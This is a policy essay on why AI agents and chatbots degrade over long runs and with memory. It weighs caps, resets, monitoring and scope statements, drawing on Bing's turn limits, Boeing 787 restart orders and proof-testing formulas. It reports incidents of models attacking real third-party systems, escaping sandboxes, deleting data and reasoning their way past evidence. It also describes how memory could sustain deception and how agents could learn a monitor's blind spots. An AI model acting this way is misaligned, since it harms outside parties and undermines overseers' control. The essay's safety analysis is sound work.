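An ordinary chat can also become a long run, even if the model never uses a tool. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a crisis hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

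Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Opus 4 during tests that year with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. The model typically first questioned the beliefs and suggested that the user seek help, but became more encouraging of the beliefs after a few turns.

OpenAI described the problem as a weakening of the model's safety training. The weights do not change during a chat, so the cause must be something in the accumulated text. It could be the text's length, or the user's messages, which may argue for a belief or describe a worsening crisis throughout the conversation. It could also be the model's own replies, since a model that has agreed with one strange claim has that agreement as an example when it responds to the next. This would be the same tendency to continue past behavior that Arike and colleagues proposed for their trading agents.

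A tester could separate these causes by padding a conversation with harmless small talk before the user says anything worrying. If the model then responds as well as it does in a short chat, length alone is probably not the cause. The cause matters when choosing a fix, because restarting a conversation after a fixed number of messages would help with all three, but training a model to handle longer contexts might help only with the first.

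Newer models seem to do better, at least in their developers' tests. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95 percent reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. But the recent Claude models' failures in Anthropic's password test show that long conversations had not become safe in general.

### Persistence or elapsed time

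OpenAI's incidents have a simpler explanation than drift. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the limits of a sandbox, while the new model kept trying. On this reading, the incidents happened because the new model was more persistent and more capable, and it would have behaved the same way on the first day as on the tenth.

The contest supports this reading, because the earlier models faced the same obstacle and gave up. The model also looked for a way out because of the obstacle, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests it had become less obedient over time. The finding about forgotten instructions is harder to explain this way, since it compares short and long runs and applies to OpenAI's models generally. Both explanations are probably partly right, but the published incidents don't show how much each contributed.

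Run length would still matter if persistence were the whole explanation. Suppose that each attempt to get around a barrier has a 2 percent chance of success. A model that makes 50 attempts gets through 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), compared with 2 percent for a model that gives up after one, even if its behavior never changes during the run. But it needs enough time to make those attempts, so a developer who tested both models for only a few minutes might see almost no difference between them.

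In September 2026, Anthropic reported four incidents that provide more detailed evidence on this question. They happened during its cybersecurity evaluations rather than in ordinary use, but the victims were real. Testers told each model to break into a fictional target and said that the model had no internet access, when a configuration error had in fact given it access. The incidents involved seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

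| Model | What it did | How it responded to evidence about its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept attacking in reruns until the evidence that the target was real became unambiguous |
| Internal research model | Broke into third-party systems | Stopped once it realized they were real, but kept attacking in most reruns |
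| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and deleted records | Knew that the company was real, and attacked much less often in reruns with hints that nobody had authorized it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third-party systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet investigated in the same depth |

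Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It does not attribute them to the length of the runs. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and it had never tested models on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

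One of Anthropic's follow-up tests comes close to comparing an old run with a fresh start. Researchers showed new copies of Mythos 5 individual tool outputs that the model had received in the old run, without the earlier transcript. The new copies were much more likely to recognize that the outputs came from a real system. Something in the history had therefore made the model worse at recognizing this.

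The difference may not have come from the many hours of work, because the history also included the original prompt, which said that the model had no internet access. The new copies did not see that prompt. Anthropic could test whether the later history also mattered by giving new copies the prompt and the outputs but nothing in between.

Comparisons between models support the explanation based on disposition. In a simulated exercise that recreated elements of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise was the same, so the model clearly made a large difference. Anthropic is cautious about applying the 30 percent figure to real systems, because the newer models took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was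 true.

An agent's permissions can matter as much as the model. In one case from the August risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting other agents on a computer cluster with sensitive resources. According to Mowshowitz, old instructions made the new agents skip permission checks, and nobody was monitoring the employee's AI use. An agent then deleted many unrelated jobs, apparently by accident. This resembles the coding agent that follows a permission after it should have expired, although a person may have written the instructions in this case. Because the necessary logs were missing, Anthropic could not determine exactly what the agent had intended, and it is impossible to tell whether the length of the run contributed to the deletion.

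### From incidents to rates

A single incident also shows only one way that a run could have gone. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack when it recognized that the systems were real, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points within the transcript. Someone who read only the original transcript might wrongly conclude that the model behaves well once it recognizes its situation. The good outcome may have been luck. Some of the bad outcomes in this section may also have been due to chance, and only repeated runs from the same starting point could show which ones were typical.

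Explanations of incidents can also change. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that this reasoning was biased and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. Neither Yue's account of her inbox nor OpenAI's account of its model has had a comparable second public investigation, so their explanations deserve less confidence than the events they describe.

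Anthropic's search for incidents comes closest to giving a rate. Anthropic first reviewed about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This review missed a set of transcripts later found to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as severe.

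The rate of one failure in 23,500 runs covers short runs as well as long ones, so it doesn't measure how often long runs fail. If only 1,000 of the 141,000 runs had lasted ten hours or more, six failures would be a rate of 0.6 percent among the long runs, about 140 times as high. If nearly all of the runs had lasted that long, the original figure would be about right. A developer with complete logs could find the rate for long runs by sorting its runs by length and counting the failures in each group.

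## Whether providers should limit memory or run length

A provider that lacks failure rates for long runs can still keep a safety claim true by stopping agents before they run longer than its tests did. Companies have tried such limits on chatbots and agents, and regulators set similar limits for machines.

### Limits on chatbots and agents

Microsoft added an AI chat service to its Bing search engine in February 2023 and later that month capped conversations at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a notice to early users, explained that very long sessions could confuse the model. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the old conversation from the model's context. By Microsoft's count, the caps affected few people, because the vast majority found their answers within five turns and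 only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), which explains the company's approach to responsible AI, lists the cap among its measures against harm, under the heading "Limiting conversational drift." But the problems it describes are repetitive, unhelpful or badly toned replies, so the cap seems to have been meant more to improve quality than to prevent danger.

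Microsoft soon raised the cap to six turns and added a counter so that users could see the limit coming. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) quotes a Microsoft executive who attributed the March 8 increase to "steady progress with quality of experience," without giving specifics. By the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023), users had 20 turns per session and 200 per day. An outsider could not tell from this information whether 20 turns in late March were as safe as five had been in February.

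OpenAI turned memory off when it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and act for its user, in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the reason was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. Such instructions could have made the agent reveal what it remembered about its user. The concern was realistic, since the model resisted only 67 percent of attempts to make it fetch private data and pass it on in one set of difficult tests, although these tests left out the product's other safeguards. OpenAI did not list the measure among its defenses against the agent's own mistakes, so the launch is a precedent for limiting memory but not a sign that OpenAI was worried about drift.

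OpenAI has since withdrawn that product, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page sends users to a successor, ChatGPT Work. The company now presents memory as an advantage, writing in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* that agents with memory "get better as teams use them." According to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI launched "dots" on September 29, 2026. These are always-on agents that have their own cloud computers and keep working between conversations. Since October 28, some users can also text their dot, which has the same memory over text as in the app. Dots reached subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan on December 2, according to Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

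Microsoft and OpenAI both said their limits could change, and both soon changed them. A customer who relied on either limit would have needed to notice the change, which is a good reason to state a limit in the safety claim as well as build it into the product.

Some agent systems have limits on their parts but not on the whole. Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*, describes a system that worked for a single operator over 23 days. It hands tasks to specialist agents, which by default stop after 5 to 10 turns, but the system keeps its records indefinitely. Confidence in a stored fact fades by a formula:

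confidence after t days = initial confidence × 2^(−t/30)

With a half-life of 30 days, a fact stored with a confidence of 0.9 falls to 0.45 after a month and 0.11 after three. Gradual fading is sensible for a user's preferences, but less suitable for a permission to delete files, which should end on a particular day, or for a prohibition, which should not fade at all. Brady calls the evidence from this deployment anecdotal, and it can't show whether 30 days is a good choice.

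### Restarting the Boeing 787

Aviation regulators have set time limits on continuous operation for a specific, well-understood reason. In 2015 Boeing told the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a fault that had come up in laboratory tests. A software counter in the 787's generator control units overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, and the unit then went into a failsafe mode. If an airline had switched on all four main units at the same time, all four would do this together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight. (A counter that stores hundredths of a second as a signed 32-bit number overflows after 248.6 days, which probably explains the figure.)

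The FAA's order in the Federal Register (2015) required airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, less than half the time to failure. Each shutdown took an hour of work and cost about $85. The FAA called this an interim measure while Boeing worked on new software. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) made the software mandatory and ended the shutdowns for any aircraft that had it. Installing it cost $425 in labor, the same as five shutdowns, or up to $1,785 if an aircraft first needed other updates. The higher amount would cover almost seven years of shutdowns, so regular restarts were a cheap way to stay safe until the software was ready.

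An airline that followed the 2015 order's 120-day limit exactly could still have run into two faults that engineers had yet to discover. AVweb's *Dreamliner Reset AD Issued* (2016) reports that all three flight control modules could reset at once after 21 days of continuous power, so the FAA ordered a restart at least every 21 days. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) addressed the other fault. After 51 days, the aircraft could lose the function that checks whether flight data is out of date, and pilots might then see an old airspeed or altitude as if it were current.

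Boeing could work backward from a known failure time of 248 days, but AI developers rarely know of a mechanism that fails at a predictable time. Compaction comes closest, since a harness can predict when the context window will fill. For most other late failures, developers can still base a limit on how long they have tested the agent, which would also protect against some faults that nobody has identified.

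### Inspection intervals

An emergency valve in a chemical plant can seize without anyone noticing until the plant needs it. Operators therefore test such equipment at fixed intervals, a practice called proof testing. The international standard for this field, IEC 61508, links the interval to the risk. HSE's *Appendix 3 Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives the simplified formula:

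average probability of failure on demand = λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden failures and T is the time between tests. The valve is known to work just after a test. The chance that it has failed by time t after the test is about λt, which rises from zero to λT just before the next test and averages λT/2.

A bad note in an agent's memory is also a hidden fault. Suppose the coding agent runs one session a day, one session in 1,000 leaves a false permission in its memory, and a reviewer removes any false entries every 30 days. On average, 0.001 × 30 / 2 = 1.5 percent of sessions then start with a false permission.

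Real inspections miss things. The engineering consultancy exida, in exida's *How does mission time proof test interval and proof test coverage impact*, adds a second term for the faults that a test never finds, which build up over the equipment's whole service life M. If c is the share of faults that the test finds:

average ≈ cλT / 2 + (1 − c)λM / 2

If the monthly review finds 80 percent of false permissions, then over a year of use 4.9 percent of sessions start with one. Reviewing weekly instead lowers this only to 3.9 percent, while a monthly review that finds 95 percent lowers it to 2.3 percent. In this example, finding more of the false permissions helps more than reviewing more often. The same applies to a nightly reset that clears the transcript but not the memory file, because whatever the reset leaves behind keeps accumulating.

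The comparison has limits. HSE restricts its formula to equipment that has to act at most once a year, while a coding agent might use its memory every day. For an agent, the formula gives the share of sessions that start with a bad note, not the chance of an accident. A plant operator can also take λ from records of many similar valves, but a developer would have to measure it for its own agent and remeasure it after changing the model.

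Plant operators state their assumptions more explicitly than AI developers tend to. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the calculation depends on how often operators test and how many of the hidden faults the tests reveal. An operator who starts testing every two years instead of every year can no longer use the old result. The test interval is therefore an assumption of the safety claim, like the one-hour limit in the coding agent's contract.

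### Caps, resets and statements of scope

"Limit" can refer to several policies. The table shows what each would mean for a provider that has tested its agent for 24 hours.

| Policy | What happens at 24 hours | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | The harness ends the run, and a person must start a new one | The agent may leave work half done, and its files remain |
| Periodic reset | The harness clears the context, the memory or both, and the work continues | The reset may delete a rule or leave a bad note in place |
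| Statement of scope | The agent carries on, but the provider's safety claim no longer applies | The customer may not notice, or may accept a risk that nobody has measured |

Bing combined a cap with a reset. It ended the session and cleared the context, but users could start again immediately, up to the daily limit. The Boeing orders required resets.

A statement of scope is the easiest to justify. The developer already knows how long its tests ran and what memory they started with, so publishing this takes little effort, and it doesn't reduce what the agent can do. It also makes clear which runs the safety claim covers. If the tests ran for up to 24 hours, a customer who runs the agent for three days knows that the claim doesn't cover the last two. However, "tested up to 24 hours" is easy to misread as "safe for 24 hours." If only four of 300 tests lasted that long and none of the four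 failed, that result would still be consistent with a failure in half of all day-long runs. The statement therefore needs to include how many tests reached the limit.

Whether a provider should also enforce a cap or a reset is harder to decide.

### Arguments for enforced limits

A limit on memory or run length works even if nobody understands the failure it prevents. An agent may fail late in a run because it has lost a rule, copied a habit or relied on an outdated note. How often each happens varies between agents, and developers have barely begun to measure it. Ending a run early leaves less time for any of these problems to build up. It also gives an agent that keeps trying to get past a barrier fewer attempts.

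An auditor can easily check compliance with limits on memory or run length, because logs can show how long a session lasted, how often the harness compacted the context and how old the loaded notes were. Establishing that an agent still has the aims it started with is much harder.

Most users might lose little if providers capped run length. At the start of 2026, the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 minutes, so a cap of several hours would have interrupted fewer than one turn in a thousand. Long runs have probably become more common since then, and the runs a cap would interrupt might be among the most valuable.

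The best experimental support for limiting memory comes from the study by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. With a design that kept only recent items, the rate of violations stayed low and fairly flat as the stream of messages grew. The design limited what the agent kept but not how long it worked, so the result supports limiting memory more than limiting run length.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued more broadly that advanced AI does not have to be a single agent that pursues goals over long periods. Many separate services could provide the same abilities, each performing a bounded task with bounded resources and then delivering a result. A large project would consist of many such tasks, and people could inspect the results in between. The recent move away from bounded tasks and toward always-on agents reflects what customers want and doesn't refute Drexler's claim that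 safer arrangements are feasible. A harder problem for his proposal is that the results of one task become the inputs of the next, so a mistake can still carry over from task to task.

*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (DeChant, 2025) is about an agent's memory of events in which it took part. Such a memory could help an agent maintain a deception by letting it keep track of what it had done and what it had told people. It could also help an agent learn when safety audits happen and what they contain. Other problems can arise without bad intent. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner go to a neighbor's apartment to borrow sugar. Later, when the robot needs sugar, it walks into the apartment without understanding that the owner had asked first. The coding agent makes much the same mistake when it applies an old permission to new files.

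DeChant also expects benefits, because a good memory is a record that people can use to monitor and explain what an agent did. To keep the benefits and reduce the risks, he proposes four principles:

1. People can interpret the memories.
2. Users can add and delete memories.
3. Users can detach the memories from the rest of the system.
4. The agent cannot edit its memories after it has formed them.

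None of these principles limits how much an agent may remember or for how long. DeChant is concerned with who controls the memory, which could matter more than its size. A short memory that the agent can rewrite may be more dangerous than a long one that it can't. Current products follow the principles unevenly. Anthropic's built-in memory stores ordinary files that people can read and delete, but the agent can also edit them. Brady's system only adds records, which suits the fourth principle but makes it harder for a user to delete something permanently.

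### Arguments against enforced limits

Restarting an agent makes a job safer only if the agent becomes more dangerous as it runs. With a constant hazard, 72 one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one 72-hour run. With the rising hazard from the earlier example, restarting every 24 hours would lower the chance of failure over three days from 4.5 to 2.2 percent. With the falling hazard, it would raise the chance from 0.3 to 0.5 percent, because the agent would go through the risky early hours three times. A developer that doesn't know which case applies can't be sure that a cap on run length helps, but it can still say that it has tested runs of that length.

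Limits also make agents less useful, sometimes in ways that affect safety. OpenAI describes a workspace agent that its accountants use to prepare the monthly accounts. If someone corrects such an agent in March and the provider wipes its memory in April, it may repeat the mistake in May. A cap on run length has a similar drawback, since each new agent has to learn the project again and may miss something that the previous one knew.

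No study supports a particular limit for agents in general. In the experiments on single runs, one model broke a rule in every run by its ninth request, while others showed almost no drift after 30 simulated quarters of pressure. Some agents lost a rule at the first compaction, which might come after ten minutes or ten hours depending on the task and the size of the context window. A limit that suits one model could be far too strict or too loose for its successor. People may also trust an arbitrary limit too much, although many violations happen early in a run, and a 24-hour cap would not prevent a deletion in the second hour.

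A badly designed reset can cause the failure it is meant to prevent. Compaction apparently removed Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval, and a full reset would have done the same unless the harness restored it. A sudden stop creates other problems. If the coding agent turns off automatic backups to repair a database and reaches its time limit before turning them on again, they may stay off, because the next agent starts with an empty context and has no reason to check them.

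Files can carry information past any limit on sessions. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* attributes part of the autonomous agent OpenClaw's appeal to having its own computer, where it could create directories and which could stay on all the time. A coding agent can leave comments, scripts and scheduled jobs in a project, and its successor will find them even if the provider has emptied the official memory. Wiping the whole computer would solve this but could destroy the work. A more practical rule might be that nothing in a file counts as permission, however official it looks, unless a user confirms it.

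Providers of open-weight models can't enforce a limit, because anyone can download the model and run it in any harness, for any length of time and with any memory. The provider can publish the conditions under which it tested the model, but only the person or company running the agent can guarantee that those conditions are met.

### Monitoring and staged release

When OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it monitored whole trajectories and paused suspicious ones instead of relying on a time limit. This lets harmless runs continue as long as they need, and it can stop a failure in the tenth minute that a 24-hour cap would allow. Unlike a cap, though, a monitor works only if it detects the problem. It can also interrupt too often. OpenAI made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but careless tuning could make it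 miss more problems.

Long runs can also make oversight harder. OpenAI warns that a model that works effectively over long periods can learn an approval system's blind spots and work around them. A monitor that reads whole trajectories may have blind spots too.

Providers can also release an agent in stages. Microsoft used a waitlist for Bing so that it could see how people used and misused the service before opening it to more of them. OpenAI first offered dots to subscribers on its more expensive plans and to some businesses, left out the UK and much of Europe, and kept them off by default for large organizations. It may also have had commercial and legal reasons for these limits. More users gained access in December.

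Adding users in stages helps providers discover unusual uses, but it doesn't make memories age faster. Only 64 days passed between the launch of dots and their release to Plus subscribers. Unless OpenAI had started testing them long before launch, nobody could have observed a dot with a year of its own history by then. A provider that wants evidence about old memories from a staged release also has to extend the permitted memory age in stages, for example from one month to three and then to twelve, and check the failure rate at each stage.

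Limits and monitoring also work well together. A provider could allow unsupervised runs up to the tested length and require a monitor, or a person's approval, for longer runs.

### An example clause

Suppose that the company behind the coding agent wants to support day-long runs with memory. It claims that the agent deletes files without permission in fewer than one run in 100. To test this, it creates 300 separate memories, each from 30 simulated days of typical work, and starts one 24-hour run from each of them. It finds no unauthorized deletions. The company could then attach the following conditions to its claim. (The numbers are invented.)

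| Condition | Evidence behind it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| A run lasts at most 24 hours | 300 clean runs of that length | The harness, which measures running time |
| The harness compacts the context at most four times | All 300 runs had at least four compactions | The harness, which counts them |
| The agent loads no note more than 30 days old | Each run started from a separate 30-day memory | The memory service, which filters by date |
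| A permission to delete ends with the task it was for | No test, since this follows from what the user agreed to | A permission system outside the model |
| The harness re-inserts the user's rules and the original task after every compaction | All 300 runs used this method | The harness, which logs each insertion |
| The model, the summarizer and the harness stay the same | The tests covered only these versions | The provider, which repeats the tests after a change |

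The runs total 7,200 hours, or one day if the company runs all 300 agents at once. Creating the memories takes another 9,000 simulated sessions, so most of the preparation is for the memory condition. A company that skipped this step could still publish the clause, but the clause would have to require an empty memory.

The company should set each limit at a value it has tested many times, not at the most extreme value any test reached. Suppose 20 of the 300 runs had eight compactions and none of those 20 failed. Those runs alone would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 14 percent, so the company has good reason to set the limit at four compactions.

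The clause also has to specify what happens when a run reaches a limit. At hour 23, the harness stops assigning new work and blocks further deletions. The agent finishes or reverses any operation in progress, such as the database repair with the backups turned off, and writes a handover note. The harness copies the user's rules into the note word for word from the original messages, so that they don't depend on the agent's summary. At hour 24, the harness withdraws the agent's access to the project. If a run reaches its compaction limit first, the same steps begin immediately, before a fifth compaction can occur.

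The user can now either read the handover note and start a new run, or let the old run continue after a warning that the one-in-100 figure no longer applies. If nobody answers, perhaps because it is the middle of the night, the agent stays stopped.

A customer with a three-day job needs three runs in a row. If each run has at most a 1 percent chance of an unauthorized deletion, the whole job has at most about a 3 percent chance. To promise at most 1 percent for the whole job, the company would need around 900 clean runs instead of 300. It should also start some of its tests from handover notes and half-finished projects, because the second and third runs start from these, unlike the original 300.

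Enforcement depends on who operates the agent. If the provider hosts it, the provider controls the harness and can guarantee most of the conditions itself. If a customer downloads the model, the conditions in the table become assumptions that the customer has to meet, and anyone who relies on the customer's agent can ask for the logs.

The company can loosen the limits as it gathers more evidence. Bing's users learned that their limit had gone from 5 turns to 20, but not what tests supported the new number. A provider using this clause would have to publish the results of enough 48-hour runs before it extended its claim to 48 hours.
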